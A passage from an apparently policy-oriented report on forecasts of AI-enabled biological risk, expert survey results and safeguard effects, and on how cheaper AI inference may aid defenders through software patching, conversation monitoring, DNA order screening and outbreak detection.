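Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio and found that it matched the best team by April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, treats the milestone as passed. The institute thinks AI has probably also passed another milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

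The study also asked about AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two kinds of safeguards. The first is that frontier models are closed and resist attempts to get around their refusals. The second is that major economies require DNA companies to screen both customers and orders. Neither condition holds in late 2026, so the 0.4% estimate does not reflect current protection.

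A later survey by the institute suggests that forecasters did not put the risk at 1.5% after AI passed the first milestone, so that figure should not be taken as the current risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the Active Site trial before its results were out. Although o3 had passed the virology milestone months before, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels differed, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the match is only suggestive. But it fits the view that a good score on a written test adds less danger than the first panel had supposed.

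Forecasters had also expected AI to help novices more than it did. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those with only the internet would complete the trial's core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

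That small reduction may not last. The forecasters said they would put the risk at 0.7% if 25% of participants with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded in a repeat of the trial. They expected only about 7% of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. However, they made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Forecasters have also previously underestimated AI's progress on biology tests.

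A separate model gives similar numbers for a narrower danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that the risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI taught many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped with planning, without new safeguards. The plausible ranges are very wide: 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. These results aren't fully independent support for the other studies, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of reviewers.

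All these estimates are opinions about an event with almost no precedent. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The estimates are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how many epidemics there will be. Experts thought strong safeguards would remove most of the risk AI added, which gives governments a reason to finish the safeguards even if the risk is very uncertain.

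### Cheaper inference for defenders

Falling prices also help defenders. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats it poses. Defenders also often get the best models first, through vetted access or because they work for the developer.

Software repair best supports this view. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and AI can find each one for $1,000. Finding them all costs $100,000, which a volunteer project probably can't afford. If the price falls a hundredfold, the same search costs $1,000, and the volunteers can run it before every release.

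Repairs can also change how long a capability stays out of reach. The time-to-reach formula assumes that the task stays equally hard, but an attack gets harder if defenders keep removing the easy flaws. If their work multiplies the amount of inference an attack needs by g each year, the cost falls by only f/g, and the time becomes

t = ln(C/b) / ln(f/g) years

If inference costs fall fivefold a year, a $50,000 attack will cost $500 in 2.9 years. If attacks also get twice as hard each year, that will take five years, and if they get harder as fast as inference gets cheaper, the attack's cost will never fall. Genewein and colleagues expect that in contests between attackers and defenders, lower costs would lead both sides to use much more AI, and the latest models might remain necessary. A defender could then spend more each year just to keep up.

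But patches help only systems that someone maintains. For a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates, g is 1. Finding a flaw also takes less time than repairing it everywhere. If a maintainer needed one hour to check each of a thousand drafted patches, the checking alone would take 25 working weeks.

Experts don't expect defenders to bring down total losses from cybercrime. In 2025, the FBI received reports from Americans of nearly $21 billion in losses, about twice as much as in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Many expected AI-enabled deception to drive the increase, and patching software does little to stop criminals from persuading victims to send money.

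Monitoring AI use gets cheaper at about the same rate as the use itself. If a developer has a second model check every conversation for 5% of the conversation's cost, the check still costs 5% after both prices fall tenfold. The developer can therefore keep checking every conversation as use grows, which would be impossible with human reviewers. However, the developer can't monitor models that people download and run on their own computers.

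DNA screening could benefit similarly. In the earlier hypothetical, expert reviews added an average of $3 to the price of each gene. If AI collected the background on each flagged order and cut the expert's time by two thirds, the added cost would fall to about $1. This would relieve some of the pressure on companies to skip screening. An expert should still make the decision, because a wrong approval could do far more damage than a delay.

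Cheaper inference could help public health agencies notice outbreaks sooner by searching hospital reports and genetic data for unusual patterns. But people still have to collect and sequence the samples, and sequencing has not been getting cheaper nearly as fast as AI. A warning is also much more useful when health workers can respond with tests, protective equipment and isolation before a vaccine exists.

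The argument that cheaper AI will help defenders is weakest for vaccines. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorize it until December. Even an instant, free design would have saved less than a week. AI might shorten other steps by planning better trials or finding faults in a production line. But volunteers' immune systems need weeks to respond, and trials have to run long enough to show whether the vaccine protects people. Manufacturers then have to make the doses, and health workers have to give them. Governments can save time by paying for factories, trial networks and stockpiles before an outbreak.
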